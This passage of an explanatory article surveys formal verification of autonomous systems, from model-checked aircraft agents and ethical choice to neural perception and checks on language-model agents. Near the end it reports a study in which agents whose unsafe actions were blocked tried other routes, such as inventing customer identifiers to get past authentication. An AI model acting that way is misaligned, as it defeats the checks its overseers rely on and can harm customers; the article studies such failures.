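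An agent can fail to learn of a danger because it never checks for it, so a specification can require the agent to keep checking, as a careful pilot keeps checking the instruments. Webster, Cameron and colleagues did this in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, for an uncrewed aircraft whose agent asks seven subsystems for information in turn. One of their properties is □◇B polled(fuel), which means that the agent believes infinitely often that it has asked about the fuel. This rules out an agent that stops asking, but it doesn't rule out a fuel gauge that gives a wrong reading.

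### Evidence that the beliefs are accurate

*Verifying autonomous systems* argues that safety involves two separate tasks. The first is to show that the agent makes only correct choices given what it believes, and the second is to find out how accurate and reliable those beliefs are. Model checking the agent deals with the first.

For the second, engineers need to measure how often each fact is wrongly missing, how often it is wrongly present, and how late it can arrive. They need to do this in the conditions where the system will work, since a detector that performs well in clear weather may fail in fog.

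A sensor's small error rate can add up over several encounters. In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues modelled an aircraft that should turn right when another approaches head-on. Its sensor detects 95% of approaching aircraft. Using PRISM, they found that the aircraft responded correctly every time in only 87% of runs. This is probably because some runs contain several encounters, and a single miss makes the whole run count as incorrect. If misses are independent, the chance of detecting every aircraft is about 90% for two encounters and 86% for three.

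According to the same report, regulators require that a single failure that could be catastrophic occur no more than once in a billion flying hours. One aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly that long, so test flights alone cannot show that an aircraft meets this requirement. Engineers have to combine them with simulation, backup sensors and analysis of the components.

The system can also check some of its own information while it is running. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a sensor that should send 20 updates a second but sends only 10. An agent with a description of its own components could detect this, tell the operator and rely on other sensors. They point out that a sensor that sends wrong data at the right rate is often harder to detect.

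### Three Rules of the Air

The aircraft studies apply this approach to rules written for human pilots. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, chose three of the British Rules of the Air, a document of about 15,000 words:

| Rule | Formula, with shortened names |
|---|---|
| When two aircraft approach head-on, each turns right | □(B approaching → B direction_right) |
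| Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise | □((B change_heading ∧ B near_aerodrome ∧ ¬B told_otherwise) → ¬B direction_right) |
| Do not taxi without permission | □(B taxiing → B taxi_clearance) |

They first wrote a simple model of the decision-maker for SPIN, which checked each rule in milliseconds. They then wrote a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans, which AJPF took minutes or hours to check. The model and the agent both satisfied all three rules. The environment had no physics. A simulated sensor unit, a navigation system and an air traffic controller sent messages arbitrarily, so the environment was essentially unrestricted for these messages.

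The first two rules can conflict. If another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome while the agent wants to change heading, one rule requires a right turn and the other forbids it. Webster and colleagues chose the two rules partly because they might conflict, so model checking did not reveal the conflict. They gave collision avoidance priority over navigation.

In the SPIN version, the second formula makes an exception for approaching aircraft. The formula for the Gwendolen agent has no such exception, so both rules can hold only if the agent never has all the conflicting beliefs at once. Presumably the agent does not record that it is changing heading while it avoids another aircraft.

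To test the checker, the researchers removed the priority. The agent then began to turn right to avoid the other aircraft but turned left again to navigate. AJPF reported a violation of the first rule.

The first formula could still miss a more basic error. In the paper's printed plans, the agent itself adds the belief `approaching` after recording its turn to the right. If a programmer deleted the plan that does this, and no other plan added the belief, the agent would ignore every warning and still satisfy the formula. A stricter property would require that whenever the sensor's warning arrives, the agent eventually turns right.

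The researchers also wrote a version that departs from the rule when a good pilot would. If the other aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right would make a collision more likely, so the new agent turns left. The original formula is false for this agent, so the researchers replaced it with separate formulas for an aircraft that intends to turn left, one that intends to turn right, and one whose intention is unknown. The agent satisfied all three. But its safety now also depends on a belief about what another pilot intends, which is harder to get right than detecting an aircraft.

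### A whole flight and a forgotten fuel level

The later study by Webster and colleagues covers a complete flight, from the parking area at one airport to the parking area at another. It has 23 properties, eight of which come from the Rules of the Air, including rules about clearance, weather and minimum distances. The other 15 come from interviews with experts about "airmanship", the things a competent pilot does without a written rule, such as checking the fuel before taxiing.

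Most of these checks used an environment that describes only the messages the subsystems can send. The researchers assumed that the sensors are always accurate, so these proofs do not cover false readings.

Turning legal language into logic involved large simplifications. One formula represents three different rules, which require pilots to turn right when aircraft meet head-on, to take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and not to fly dangerously close to other aircraft. The formula requires that if the agent believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes that it has switched to the flight phase "emergency avoid". Meeting this requirement is enough to comply with the rules only if the route planner then finds a safe route to the right, the flight controls follow it, and the switch happens in time.

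One check revealed an error that simulated flights had missed. The agent asks for its fuel level at three points in the flight and should delete the old value each time, but it deleted the value at only two of them. It could therefore hold two different beliefs about its fuel level at once and approve a route for which it had too little fuel. In the simulations, the aircraft always had plenty of fuel, so the error had no effect. The model checker found the error in under six minutes. After the researchers added the missing deletion, the full check succeeded after almost two hours.

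This example shows that the two tasks overlap. The fuel gauge was accurate, and the false belief came from the agent's own program. Model checking can find outdated or contradictory beliefs of this kind if an engineer thinks to write a property about them.

### Staying 500 feet away

A rule that aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart is about distance, which a model made only of messages does not contain. Webster and colleagues therefore added positions, headings and speeds for their own aircraft and one intruder that approaches head-on at the same height. The property was

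□¬B separation_unsafe

and the program added this belief exactly when the distance fell below 500 feet. In this model, the belief is always accurate, so a proof about the belief is also a proof about the modelled distance.

With the sensor range fixed at 20,000 feet, there was only one run to check. The researchers then varied the range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and AJPF confirmed the property in all 1,001 cases. The environment was a simulated encounter rather than an unrestricted one, and it did not include an intruder that came from the side or changed course.

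They compared the model with a detailed flight simulator, which used the same encounter and a range of 20,000 feet:

| Version | Smallest distance between the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Flight simulator | 820 feet |
| First model | 1,129 feet |
| Model with gradual turns | 929 feet |

In the first model, the aircraft changed heading instantly. The researchers added the simulator's turning rate, 0.83 degrees per second, and repeated the check, and the property still held. The remaining error of 109 feet makes the model look safer than the simulator. This doesn't matter when the simulated distance is 820 feet, but it would if the aircraft came within 550 feet.

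A more detailed environment can also make a check less thorough. If the intruder's modelled course never brings it close, the warning never arrives, and the checker never runs the plans that respond to it. An environment that may or may not send the warning covers both cases. Webster and colleagues therefore recommend several models with different amounts of detail.

### Guarantees about effects

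Some researchers want proofs about effects in general, not only for a single manoeuvre. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a car, the conclusion could be that it does not hit anyone, or that the probability of hitting someone is below some limit, and it need not mention the agent's beliefs.

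Such a proof depends on the world model. In his 2021 slides, also titled *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher argues that all probabilistic models of real environments are wrong, often very wrong, and that nobody knows by how much. With complex learned controllers, even small errors in the model can have huge effects, so he considers evidence from such models weak. He would rather limit the proof to the agent and test the rest of the system.

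This objection is strongest when a model gives a single value or probability for something uncertain. An over-approximation avoids committing to one value. For example, the distance proof for cars covers a range of braking rates, so nobody has to know how hard a particular car will brake. The engineer still has to justify the limits of that range, but that is easier than predicting the exact behaviour.

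An engineer who proves only statements about an agent's beliefs still needs a world model to show that the system prevents collisions. To conclude that two aircraft stay 500 feet apart, for example, the engineer has to describe how they move. An error in this description would not invalidate the proof about the agent.

### When every option breaks a rule

A rule against choosing anything that leads to harm gives no guidance when every option could cause harm. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues developed Ethan, a version of Gwendolen for such cases. If the agent's usual plans do not apply or have failed, it requests new ones from a separate planner, which labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate.

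The agent first compares the worst violation in each plan. If these are equally serious, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that level, and then compares the next level down. In one example, the brakes of an uncrewed aircraft fail on the runway. The numbers show how serious each violation is, with 4 the worst:

| Plan | Possible violations |
|---|---|
| Turn left | damage to the aircraft itself (1), hitting runway lights (2) |
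| Turn right | damage to the aircraft itself (1), hitting a person (3) |
| Continue straight on | hitting a manned aircraft (4) |

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) summarises a proof by model checking that the agents never carry out a plan they know to be unethical if an ethical one is available, and otherwise choose the least unethical plan.

Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a similar check in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* for a robot that follows Asimov's three laws, which they used only as a test case. The environment supplied every combination of comparisons between the robot's possible tasks, so under each law either task in a pair could be better or the two could be equally good. AJPF confirmed that the robot chose a task that violated the third law (self-protection) only if every alternative violated the first or second.

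These proofs do not show that the ranking is right. The program printed in the Ethan paper numbers the four concerns in reverse, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. Under the paper's rule for comparing plans, the aircraft would then fly straight on towards the manned one. The reversed numbering is probably a misprint, since the paper reports that the agent turned left. But an agent that used it would still pass a check that it follows its ranking.

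A reasonable-looking rule can also have unintended consequences. Dennis and Fisher programmed a smart home with the principle of double effect, which forbids using something bad as a means to something good. They gave "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lights use energy, and "people are safe" a value of 10. In a fire at night, people need light to get out. Turning on the lights was therefore a bad means to a good end, so the house did not evacuate them.

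The program had followed the principle correctly. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend a second kind of property, about particular situations where people agree on the right answer, such as "if there is a fire, the house always evacuates, by day or night".

### What a regulator can use

A regulator that certifies an uncrewed aircraft has to judge decisions that a pilot would normally make. British guidance from 2010, cited by Webster and colleagues, required such aircraft to be as safe as manned ones, to behave equivalently to them, and to fit in with other airspace users and air traffic control. A proof that the agent follows a rule for pilots supports the requirement of equivalent behaviour. The researchers would submit the proof together with the results from the physical model and the comparison with the simulator.

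A proof about an agent's beliefs would be only part of the evidence for certification. Webster and colleagues say that following the Rules of the Air is not enough. The sensors, motors, flight controls and the software that connects them to the agent also need approval. Fisher and colleagues also stress that certification is a legal judgement, not a scientific one. It means that the remaining risk is acceptable, but doesn't guarantee that the system is safe.

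In 2018, they found that standards generally ignored autonomy, with a few exceptions such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. Existing procedures often assumed that engineers could list all hazards in advance and that the list would stay the same during the system's life. In response, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) proposed a roadmap towards guidelines for regulators in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*.

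DO-178C, the 2011 standard for aviation software, gives formal proofs more attention than its predecessor did, and a supplement, DO-333, deals with them specifically. But Webster and colleagues expect that AJPF itself would have to go through a strict approval process before a regulator could accept its results.

A regulator would also have to check that the formulas mean the same as the rules. In the technical report accompanying the PRISM study, the formula for the taxi rule contains an extra "not". As written, it allows the aircraft to taxi only when it believes it does not have clearance. The formula is correct in the conference paper. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating such formulas back into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can compare them with the original requirements.

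## Can the method be used where perception or decisions are learned?

The cruise-control car's abstraction layer derives facts by comparing numbers with thresholds. Many newer systems instead use a neural network to derive facts from camera images, and some also use a neural network to make decisions.

If only the perception is learned, the decision-maker is still a program with readable plans. A proof in an unrestricted environment still holds, because it already covers every combination of the declared facts that the network could report, including wrong ones. But the proof gives no reason to believe that the reported facts are true. If the decisions are learned, there are no plans to check.

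### Leaving the network out

Verifying an image-processing network directly is hard because existing tools handle only networks of modest size, and nobody can write a formula that describes every picture of a runway in rain or low sun. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) therefore leave out the network and the camera and analyse the rest of the system. They calculate what the network would have to report for the whole system to be safe.

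One example is an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a network with 24 layers, estimates the plane's distance from the line and its heading from a camera picture. A controller then chooses to turn left, turn right or go straight. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

The smallest model has three positions (left, centre, right) and three headings (left, straight, right), so the network can report nine different estimates. The researchers first assumed perfect perception and found no violations, which ruled out errors in the controller. They then let the network report any estimate at any time, whatever the plane's true position. In this unrestricted environment, the plane can leave the taxiway.

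To find the missing assumption, an algorithm works backwards from the violations:

1. It combines the controller with a model of the plane's movement and marks every violation as an error.
2. It also marks a state as an error if the plane can get from there to a violation before the next estimate arrives, because better perception would come too late.
3. It groups the states that are indistinguishable given the information the assumption may use. If one state in a group is an error, the whole group counts as an error.
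4. It places no restriction on sequences of estimates that can never occur.
5. It removes the errors. The sequences that remain are the assumption.

If the assumption may refer to both the estimates and the plane's true state, it is the weakest one that guarantees the modelled system is safe. The system is then safe with a given network and camera exactly when they satisfy the assumption, so a stricter one would reject some harmless networks. The algorithm adapts one that Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer had developed for ordinary software. In the Liverpool studies, by contrast, the engineers had to think of the assumptions themselves.

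### An assumption with seven states

For the smallest model, the assumption has seven states, which correspond to the seven situations the plane can be in:

| Position and heading | Safe commands |
|---|---|
| centre, straight | left, straight, right |
| centre, heading left | straight, right |
| centre, heading right | straight, left |
| left, straight | straight, right |
| left, heading left | right |
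| right, straight | straight, left |
| right, heading right | left |

Suppose the plane is on the centre line and heading straight, but the network reports that it is on the left. The controller turns right, so the plane is now on the right and heading right, and only a left turn is safe. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left: the correct one, "right, heading straight" and "centre, heading right". The assumption allows all three, because even the two wrong estimates lead to the safe turn. The other six would make the controller steer the plane off the taxiway or turn it too far.

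Finer models divide the distance from the line into more intervals:

| Intervals | States of controller and plane | States of the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

These assumptions use only the network's estimates, because a real plane has no direct access to its true position. In general, leaving out the true position makes an assumption stricter, and sometimes no usable assumption is left. Here it makes the assumptions no stricter, because the modelled plane always starts on the line and responds to each command in exactly one way, so the estimates determine the commands and therefore the plane's position.

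The sizes in the table fit this explanation. The 101 positions and three headings give 303 combinations. The plane can reach 301 of them, which is also the number of states in the assumption.

A real plane is less predictable than the model. If a gust or a wet surface moves it further than the model predicts, the assumption no longer matches the plane's actual position, and an estimate that the assumption allows could be dangerous. The result doesn't establish how good the network is, but it depends on an accurate model of how the plane moves.

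### Testing and monitoring the network

The assumption still needs support. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof about the network and camera infeasible, so they propose tests and a runtime monitor instead.

For the tests, a second algorithm turns the assumption into separate rules for single images. One rule covers images taken when the plane is on the right and heading right, and accepts any of the three estimates that lead to a left turn. If the network followed all the rules on every image, the assumption would hold. A test can only check the images in its collection, but it needs no image sequences and does not count harmless mistakes as failures. The researchers left testing and training with these rules for later work, though their industrial partner already used them to help work out requirements for the network.

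The monitor checks the sequence of estimates and aborts when an estimate violates the assumption. To find out how often this would happen, the researchers measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images and built a probabilistic model. They used PRISM to confirm that the monitored system never breaks either safety rule. But the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the journey gets longer. It rises more slowly when the network is more accurate.

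According to the published error rates, when the plane is on the right and heading right, the modelled network gets both position and heading correct only about 31% of the time. Counting the two harmless mistakes as well, about 74% of its estimates are acceptable, so the monitor aborts in the other 26% of cases. These percentages rest on the PRISM model's assumption that errors in position and heading are independent. The guarantee is therefore that the system stops steering before it causes a violation. Someone still has to make sure that the plane can stop, or that a pilot can take over, in time.

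### How safe is a network that breaks the assumption?

A violated assumption leaves open how likely an accident is. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, calculate this probability for TaxiNet without a monitor. They measured the network's errors separately in bright and dark images, because it estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright ones but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The table gives the probability that the plane strays too far from the line within 40 steps, if it starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%:

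| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 3.0% |
| bright | dark | 32.3% |
| dark | bright | 36.8% |
| dark | dark | 55.1% |
| mixed images | mixed images | 30.7% |

The error rate averaged over bright and dark days is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one, so an average can overstate or understate the error rate on a given day.

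They also derive an upper limit on the probability of failure when the light changes in an unknown order. Suppose that in each listed kind of light, a stretch of taxiing fails with probability at most ε and otherwise leaves the plane in an acceptable state to start the next stretch. Then the probability of a failure within k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>. With ε = 5%, that is about 40% for ten stretches. Like an unrestricted environment, this covers the listed conditions in every order, but it doesn't cover conditions missing from the list, such as fog.

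Another approach accounts for the network's uncertainty. In Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues' *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the network returns a set of possible states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A shield then allows only commands that are acceptable in every state in the set.

In the small taxiing model, a set containing both "right, heading right" and "left, heading left" would leave no command, since one state requires a left turn and the other a right turn. Scarbro and colleagues call this a stuck state and suggest handing over to manual control. The chosen probability also holds only if the images used to calibrate the sets resemble those the plane encounters in use, so calibration on a sunny day doesn't cover taxiing at night.

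*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies a similar idea to cruise control. The method works out which true states could have produced the network's output, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. In the earlier calculation for two cars, the gap had to be more than 55.1 m. If a camera gave a reading of 60 m but the true gap could be anything from 50 to 65 m, the controller would assume 50 m, which is below that minimum.

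In simulation, the correction prevented the safety violation in 33 of 45 scenarios where the original system had failed, and increased the time to finish by only 2.8% on average. The researchers link the other 12 failures to a poor fit between the network and their description of its errors. They learned that description from data with another neural network, so it shares the basic weakness of the perception it is meant to correct.

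Other researchers check whether the description still fits, or include perception in the proof. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) measures how well a model of perception fits a new environment and weakens the safety guarantee if the fit is poor. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera and its surroundings with a learned substitute, then calculates every state the resulting system can reach. The proof applies to the real system only as far as the substitute can produce everything the real camera could.

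An estimated distance or angle can be compared with its true value. It is harder to define a fact such as "the gripper is holding an object" in terms of a network's internal numbers, and *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calls writing such specifications an open challenge. The same difficulty applies to monitors because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, their validity depends on correctly translating physical and neural states into symbols.

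### A language model that makes the choices

When a language model chooses the actions, a model checker can still explore what it does by querying it. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, built a tool for this. It needs a Markov decision process that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each and the probabilities of what happens next. The tool then repeats four steps:

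1. It describes the current situation in a prompt and asks for an action.
2. It extracts the action from the answer. If the answer names no valid action, it can use a default.
3. It adds every situation that could follow from this action.
4. It continues with the new situations until none is left.

The result is a Markov chain, because the language model's answers determine every choice. Storm then calculates the probability of a bad outcome. The tool treats the model as a black box, so the same procedure works for any language model.

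The researchers tested five small open models, with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the first, a taxi must not run out of fuel. In the second, a walker on a frozen four-by-four grid must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The walker moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. In the third, a trader must not lose all money and shares. For comparison, the researchers also checked small networks trained on each task by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

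| Decision-maker | Runs out of fuel | Falls into the water | Goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0% | 98% | no result within 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 97% | 15% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained networks | 0% | 18% | 0% |

Mistral only ever reaches four squares on the lake, so its 0% is less impressive than it looks. On this map those squares must be the top row, where it slides back and forth without ever reaching the goal. DeepSeek's 0% for the taxi covers only six situations, and two of its answers contained no valid action. The tool checks the model together with the prompt and the rule for interpreting answers, so a different default for invalid answers could change the result.

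Most of the time is spent waiting for the language model. DeepSeek, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took over four hours for the 17 situations on the lake, or about 15 minutes each. Larger models would probably choose better, and we can infer little about them from these scores, but the method's two main conditions would still apply.

### Why a known environment and no memory are strong conditions

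The percentages hold for a lake where every move slips sideways two thirds of the time. For a road, nobody has a complete list of situations with correct probabilities. An engineer could avoid needing these probabilities by using an unrestricted environment, as was done for the cruise-control agent, and then check only what the model chooses given its inputs.

A model without memory could be checked by querying it once for each input set. The car has 16 input sets, so if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, 16 queries would establish whether it ever accelerates without `safe`. The satellite's 25 facts would require more than 33 million queries.

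Even the simple cruise-control agent has memory, since it brakes when it loses the belief `safe`. Language-model agents usually receive a record of earlier steps in their prompt. The number of possible records multiplies with each step. Because the record keeps growing, the search never returns to a situation it has already explored, so it has no natural end. An engineer could limit the record to the last few steps, but the result would then hold only for an agent with the same limit.

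Gross and colleagues also fix the random seeds so that the same prompt always produces the same answer. A deployed model often picks its words partly at random and might choose an action that never came up in the check. Checking such a model would require the probabilities of its possible answers, which the software they used to run the models did not provide. A new model version or a reworded prompt requires a new check.

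### Treating the model as part of the environment

Some recent work checks the program around a language-model agent instead of the agent itself. This is usually an ordinary program that passes the model information, carries out its tool calls and sometimes asks a person for approval. Engineers can check it by treating the model as an environment that may output anything, as they treated the road and the driver for the cruise-control agent.

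*Agentproof* (2026) checks agents whose steps form a fixed graph. It extracts the graph automatically from programs written with any of four common frameworks, then checks it for structural faults, such as dead ends, and for violations of rules about the order of steps.

Suppose an agent handles refunds. The model reads a request and proposes an amount, a person approves it, and a tool pays the money. If the graph also contains a direct connection from the proposal to the payment, the checker returns that path as a counterexample, however rarely the model would take it. If every path to the payment passes through the approval step, no output of the model can skip approval, as long as the running program follows the graph.

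The tool checks graphs with up to 5,000 steps in under a second. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the 2026 survey by Pierre Dantas and colleagues, reports that in a test on 18 selected workflows, 27% had structural faults and 55% broke a rule that required human approval. The graph has to exist in advance, but many agents make up their plans as they go, so there is no complete graph to check.

A program can also check each proposed change before it takes effect. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), agents may propose anything, including changes caused by hallucinations or deliberate attacks. The system checks each proposal against declared invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, and the paper proves that no proposal can break them. For the refund agent, an invariant could be that no refund exceeds the original price.

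Neither approach can prove that the model chooses well. The refund agent could respect every invariant and still reject all honest customers, or propose refunds for dishonest ones, which a tired employee then approves. *Agentproof* states that it doesn't try to prove that a model's output is true. The proof about invariants also doesn't cover invariants that fail to express what people want.

How much a program can enforce depends on what it can check. A program can easily compare a refund with a price, but it is much harder to decide whether a complaint is justified. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) notes that if checking an answer is as hard as producing it, the check effectively depends on human judgement. It also recommends letting the agent stop and request a review when it lacks evidence, because forcing it to produce a result encourages guessing.

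Agents may also complete few tasks when their unsafe actions are blocked. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of two open models on customer-service tasks, in which a safety layer stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the layer blocked one route, the agents often tried another, for example by inventing customer identifiers to get past an authentication check.

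A different system, Agent-C, applies its rules while the model is generating a tool call, so the model produces a permitted call instead of having a forbidden one rejected. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and the share of successful tasks from 66.1% to 70.6%. The two studies used different models and tasks, so we can't tell how much of the difference in their results comes from the design.

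### How strong is the evidence?

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* covers 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. It identifies writing correct specifications as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. 96.1% of its translations were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2% of cases.

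GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do much better. But if any translator, human or machine, gives the checker the wrong formula, the checker can pass an unsafe plan.

Dantas and colleagues also rated nine main claims in the field using GRADE, a scale from medicine for certainty of evidence. They rated two claims "Moderate" and seven "Very Low", the lowest rating, which means that further studies are likely to find substantially different numbers. The results about workflow graphs, blocked actions and Agent-C are among the seven. Each of these claims rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains.

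The low ratings apply to measurements, such as how many workflows contain faults or how often an agent finishes its task. They don't weaken a correct proof that a program enforces a rule, but they make it hard to predict how much safer an agent will be in practice.

The survey may also have missed relevant work. One person selected the studies, and when the researchers repeated the search in September 2026, they found only 13 of the original 38. They also found ten eligible studies that were already available at the time of the first search.
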